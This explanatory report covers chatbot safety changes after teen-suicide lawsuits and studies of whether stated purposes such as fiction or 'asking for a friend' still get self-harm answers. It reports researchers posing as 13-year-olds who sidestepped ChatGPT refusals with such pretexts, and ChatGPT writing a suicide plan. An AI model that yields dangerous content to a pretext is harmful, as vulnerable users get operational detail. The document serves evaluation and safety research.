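The ban depends on Character.AI knowing which users are under 18. The company announced an age-assurance system along with the ban, but Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warns that users enter their own date of birth and can easily fake it. Hwb describes the ban as still in preparation, so its warning may predate the new checks. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, gives 25 November 2025 as the date the ban took effect.

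Meta took a similar but temporary step in January 2026. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* reports that the company would remove AI characters for teenagers worldwide within weeks, until it had a revised version with more parental oversight. The removal covered users who gave a teenage birth date and users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's technology identified as minors. Meta kept its general assistant available to teenagers, who could presumably still ask it to play a character unless its own protections prevent that.

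Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and a new owner could end its restriction on open-ended chat for teenagers unless a law or a settlement prevented it. TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* reports that the company planned to keep operating while it looked for a buyer, with an auction due to finish in late November or early December. RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that it might close the platform if no sale went through.

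### How far the lawsuits explain the changes

Several changes came soon after a suit, but timing alone doesn't show that a suit caused them.

| Change | Announced | Status | Evidence of a link to a suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe completions (OpenAI) | August 2025 | In use since GPT-5 | None; earlier than *Raine* |
| Parental controls (OpenAI) | 26 August 2025 | In use since autumn 2025 | Announced the day the Raines sued |
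| Routing to reasoning models (OpenAI) | Early September 2025 | In use by October 2025 | Timing |
| Age prediction (OpenAI) | September 2025 | General rollout from January 2026 | Timing |
| No open-ended chat for minors (Character.AI) | 29 October 2025 | Phased in from 24 November 2025 | Followed several suits; the company cited other reasons |
| Banner for fictional scenarios (Anthropic) | 2025 | In use on Claude.ai | None |
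| No AI characters for teenagers (Meta) | January 2026 | Announced as temporary | None; followed reports about chats with minors |
| Trusted Contact (OpenAI) | 7 May 2026 | Rollout began that day | Timing |
| Safety summaries (OpenAI) | 14 May 2026 | Part of ChatGPT | Timing |
| ChatGPT for Teens (OpenAI) | 18 August 2026 | Launched that day | Timing |

OpenAI came closest to acknowledging a connection on 26 August 2025, when it wrote that it had planned to describe its safeguards after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to share more immediately. The deaths brought the announcement forward but may not have led to the features themselves, since OpenAI wrote a week later that the work was already under way.

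Character.AI's restriction took effect before the reported settlements of January 2026, so it can't have come from a final agreement, though the two sides may have been negotiating by then. OpenAI has not adopted one of the Raines' main demands, that ChatGPT automatically end a conversation when suicide methods come up. Its changes mostly let the conversation continue, with less detailed answers or a more cautious model.

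Companies have some reason to be careful about saying that a lawsuit prompted a safety change. California's Evidence Code stops plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, so that defendants aren't punished for making them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this protection does not apply to strict liability claims. If the courts treat ChatGPT as a product, the Raines could offer safe completions as evidence that a safer design was possible. OpenAI could reply that the method reached users in August 2025, almost five months after Adam said he was building a character. The jury would then need to know how far research on the method had progressed by March.

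## Tests of whether framed requests still succeed

Researchers can test whether a false purpose still gets someone a dangerous answer by asking a chatbot the same question many times and counting the results. OpenAI and other companies have changed their products considerably since August 2025, but a list of changes doesn't show whether such requests still succeed. Court filings can't show this either, because each covers one person's conversations with the model available at the time. In July 2025, a month before the Raine family sued, researchers at Northeastern University reported that changing the stated context could bypass several chatbots' self-harm safeguards. Later tests are larger, but none of their published results isolates the effect of a stated purpose.

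### Researchers posing as 13-year-olds

*Fake Friend* (2025), a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, describes two tests of GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. In one, researchers opened three ChatGPT accounts as invented 13-year-olds: a girl with suicidal thoughts, a girl fixated on losing weight and a boy curious about alcohol and drugs. They spent up to two hours on each account, working through 20 prepared prompts and taking up some of ChatGPT's suggestions. When ChatGPT refused, they claimed to be asking for a friend or for an educational purpose, which they report "easily sidestepped" the refusals. ChatGPT wrote a suicide plan for the girl with suicidal thoughts 65 minutes after she registered.

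In the other test, they sent each of the same 60 prompts to GPT-4o 20 times through its API, the connection that outside developers use. They labelled 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful, meaning the reply could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements.

The 53% figure is almost no evidence about the effect of stating a purpose, because only one of the 60 prompts stated one and the researchers didn't send a matching version without it. The prompts also cover much more than suicide, and a few are ordinary questions, such as which foods help with stress.

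The evidence about stated purposes comes from the chats on the three accounts. In its key findings, the Center doesn't say how many requests were refused or what share of the refusals were reversed after researchers stated a purpose. It also didn't test whether repeating the request would have worked, so some of those refusals might have turned into answers without a stated purpose.

The API results suggest that repeating a refused prompt would seldom have worked. All 638 harmful replies came from 36 of the 60 prompts, which produced one about 89% of the time (638 of 720). The other 24 prompts never did in 20 attempts each. GPT-4o's answers therefore depended much more on the prompt than on chance. If a refusal turned into an answer right after a researcher gave a purpose, the new message was probably the cause, though persistence alone might have been enough. For the same reason, chance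 is a less likely explanation for the change in ChatGPT's answer to Adam Raine in March, unless the model behaved differently by the summer.

ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts, compared with 36 through the API, even though the Center tried each prompt 20 times there. The Center suspects that hidden instructions in ChatGPT made the model more compliant. The claimed purposes and the earlier parts of each conversation could also explain the gap.

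In *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reviewed more than three hours of these chats for the Associated Press. They found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning, often shared something useful such as a crisis line, and then provided the harmful content. OpenAI saw the report before publication and said it was working on better ways to detect distress, but it didn't directly address the findings.

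### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o

In October 2025, the Center published a comparison of GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5. Researchers sent each model 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that they judged 63 of GPT-5's replies harmful (53%) and 52 of GPT-4o's (43%).

This is weak evidence that GPT-5 was more dangerous. If the two models were equally safe and the replies were independent samples, a gap of at least 11 replies would appear by chance about 15% of the time. A prompt-by-prompt comparison could be more conclusive. GPT-4o's rate also fell from 53% in the summer test to 43% in this one, so different prompts or a different version of the model can change the rate as much as switching to GPT-5 did.

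One prompt did use a fictional framing, asking for a farewell letter to a character's parents. GPT-4o refused to write it, and GPT-5 offered to help. The Center counts that reply against GPT-5, but under Sam Altman's September rule ChatGPT should help adults with stories that depict suicide. Press accounts of this comparison mention no teenage personas, so it isn't clear whether GPT-5 should have treated the user as an adult.

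Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, reports a much larger difference, with GPT-5 encouraging the user to continue in 99% of cases and GPT-4o in 9%. That would be alarming if GPT-5 was offering more harmful content, but OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to keep talking to people in distress, and the 99% figure doesn't distinguish between these kinds of encouragement.

OpenAI objected that the comparison did not reflect its early October update or new measures such as routing and parental controls, and that it used the API, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections. The first objection is fair for current users, but it doesn't apply to the version of GPT-5 that people had been using since August. The second is weaker because ChatGPT gave harmful answers to more of the prompts than the API did in the summer test, and OpenAI runs its own published tests on models without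 the product's extra safeguards.

The Center blamed the new training method, claiming that safe completions prevent unsafe output less effectively than refusals did, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). The farewell letter is at least the kind of reply one would expect from a model that looks for a safe way to help. But GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training method.

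### OpenAI's figures for the October update

According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the updated GPT-5 reached ChatGPT on 3 October, after work with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI tested it on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader found that it met the company's standard for desired behaviour 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the 15 August version.

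The failure rate on these conversations therefore fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%. OpenAI estimated a similar 65% reduction in actual use. Mental health clinicians also compared the updated model with GPT-4o on a sample of 630 and found 52% fewer undesired answers. All three methods showed a reduction, so a real improvement is likely, although OpenAI designed all three.

OpenAI set the standard itself, and whether a reply meets it can be uncertain, since clinicians who rated replies in this work agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The company also chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 9% isn't the failure rate for everyone who mentions suicide. Failures could still matter because so many people use ChatGPT. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. O'Brien and Ortutay cite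 an estimate of about 800 million users. If they all used ChatGPT every week, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people.

OpenAI separately tested long conversations in which the user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. The 91% comes from a different set of cases, so the two figures don't show that long conversations had become safer than short ones. OpenAI's account of these tests doesn't mention fiction or research. Some simulated users may have said they were asking for those purposes, but the results don't report such cases separately.

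OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) reports a less favourable conclusion from British psychologists, who found in November that ChatGPT-5 failed to flag risky behaviour and encouraged delusional beliefs. This finding is closer to the allegations about Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini than to Adam Raine's claim about a character, since a deluded user isn't using a pretext.

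### The 2026 system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (6 August 2026) is a system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. It compares two new models, Sol and Luna, with earlier versions of ChatGPT. The table shows the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's safety policies on self-harm.

| Self-harm test | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
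|---|---|---|---|
| Final reply in a difficult conversation | 87.5% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| All replies in a long simulated conversation | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Reply to text with an image | 89.4% | 93.8% | 92.3% |
| Reply to a user under 18 | 98.2% | 97.7% | 98.7% |

The long-conversation test is the most like the cases in the lawsuits, because its simulated user adapts to what the model writes. It is also the only test in the table where Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor, breaking the rules in 9.9% of replies compared with 3.3% for the earlier model. OpenAI saw no such increase when it tried Sol with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The company estimated in 2025 that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, so a trial with real users has to be very large to detect a change in how the model handles such messages.

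A per-reply score can also understate how often users encounter failures. If each reply had a 9.9% chance of breaking the rules, independently of the others, about 65% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one bad reply, compared with 29% at the June rate. Failures probably cluster, which would make these figures too high, and OpenAI chose difficult cases. But Adam Raine needed only one full answer "for a character", so the share of conversations with such an answer would be more informative than the share of replies.

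thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on an earlier card, objects that OpenAI's measures only ask whether a model broke the policy, and not whether the reply helped or harmed the user. By such a measure, a cold reply with a helpline number could do as well as one that kept a frightened person talking.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes a test that bears more directly on framings. It uses conversations about self-harm or violence in which the user's intent can typically be recognized only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI tested the model alone and with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. It reports significant gains over earlier models on every test set. A user who describes despair one day and asks for help with a story the next would fit this test well, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it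 included such cases.

OpenAI also found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer harmless ones, so it did not become safer just by refusing more. But the comparison combines many subjects, and Astra might not refuse novelists writing about suicide any less often than GPT-5.6 did.

OpenAI tests pretexts and other tricks most directly in its jailbreak evaluations, where an attacker tries to get around a model's training. For Astra, the fixed set of attacks covers biological weapons, violence and cybersecurity but not self-harm, so a high score doesn't show whether a suicidal user can still get around the training by claiming to be writing fiction.

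Anthropic's tests are more relevant because the messages it classes as ambiguous include fiction and research about suicide, and its July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 also covered unnecessary refusals. But a single score for the ambiguous group would still combine messages from honest writers with messages from people in danger.

The table compares what the other tests cover.

| Test | Fiction | Research or education | Long conversations | Legitimate requests refused |
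|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, chats, summer 2025 | Plans and letters described as fictional | Yes, after refusals | Yes, up to two hours | Not counted |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, API, summer 2025 | No stated fictional purpose | One prompt of 60 | No | Not counted |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, October 2025 | At least one prompt | Not mentioned in press accounts | Not mentioned in press accounts | Not mentioned in press accounts |
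| OpenAI, October 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, in a separate set | No figure given |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, August 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, simulated | No figure given |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, with intent spread over several messages | Tested, but not for self-harm separately |

### What a good test would need

A better test would use matched requests. Researchers would write a large set of questions and ask each in four versions: with and without a stated purpose, and with and without an earlier message that describes suicidal thoughts. Everything else would stay the same. Graders would then count the replies that contain operational detail, without knowing which version they were reading. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

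| Share of replies with operational detail | No purpose given | Story given as the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier risk signal | 4% | 12% |
| Earlier risk signal | 3% | 11% |

The average failure rate across the four versions is 7.5%, so a system card could report that 92.5% of replies were safe, similar to OpenAI's real scores. That average would hide that mentioning a story tripled the failure rate for users who had disclosed nothing, and that disclosure helped little. Suicidal users who mentioned a story still got operational detail 11% of the time. If that figure fell to 3%, mentioning a story would at least have no effect after a disclosure.

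Detecting a rise from 4% to 12% would take about 180 conversations per version, by the usual standard of an 80% chance of finding a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a rise from 4% to 6% would take about 1,900. The conversations should use different questions wherever possible, because repeating one question 20 times mostly gives the same result, as the Center's API test showed.

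The timing of the purpose matters too, so the test should include purposes given at the start and after a refusal. Adam Raine and Luca Walker reportedly gave a purpose and denied being in danger together. To separate the effects of the two, researchers could respond to a refusal in four ways: repeat the question, only deny being in danger, only give a purpose, or both deny being in danger and give a purpose.

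Role-play needs a different comparison because the user states no purpose that researchers could add or remove. Researchers could present the same despairing words as the user's own in one conversation and as spoken by the user's character in another, then count how often the chatbot steps outside the story to ask whether the user is safe.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score unless the test also counted refusals of legitimate requests. The test should include scenes, essays and research tasks that need no operational detail, and record whether the assistant helped fully, helped partly or refused. For requests that follow a risk signal, graders should count refusals separately and record whether the assistant kept talking to the user.

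Researchers also need to test the product people use, because OpenAI's router and safety summaries may not affect an API test. A summary written in one chat can only help in a later one, so testers would have to return to the same account after an hour, a week and a month. Common Sense Media found that Claude held firm when testers changed the subject, which covers part of this, but not a user who comes back later with a story.

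Outside researchers can run most of these comparisons, though only the developer can switch off each safeguard to see what it contributes. Either could publish the counts but withhold the exact wording of the requests, so that readers can't copy the framings that still work.
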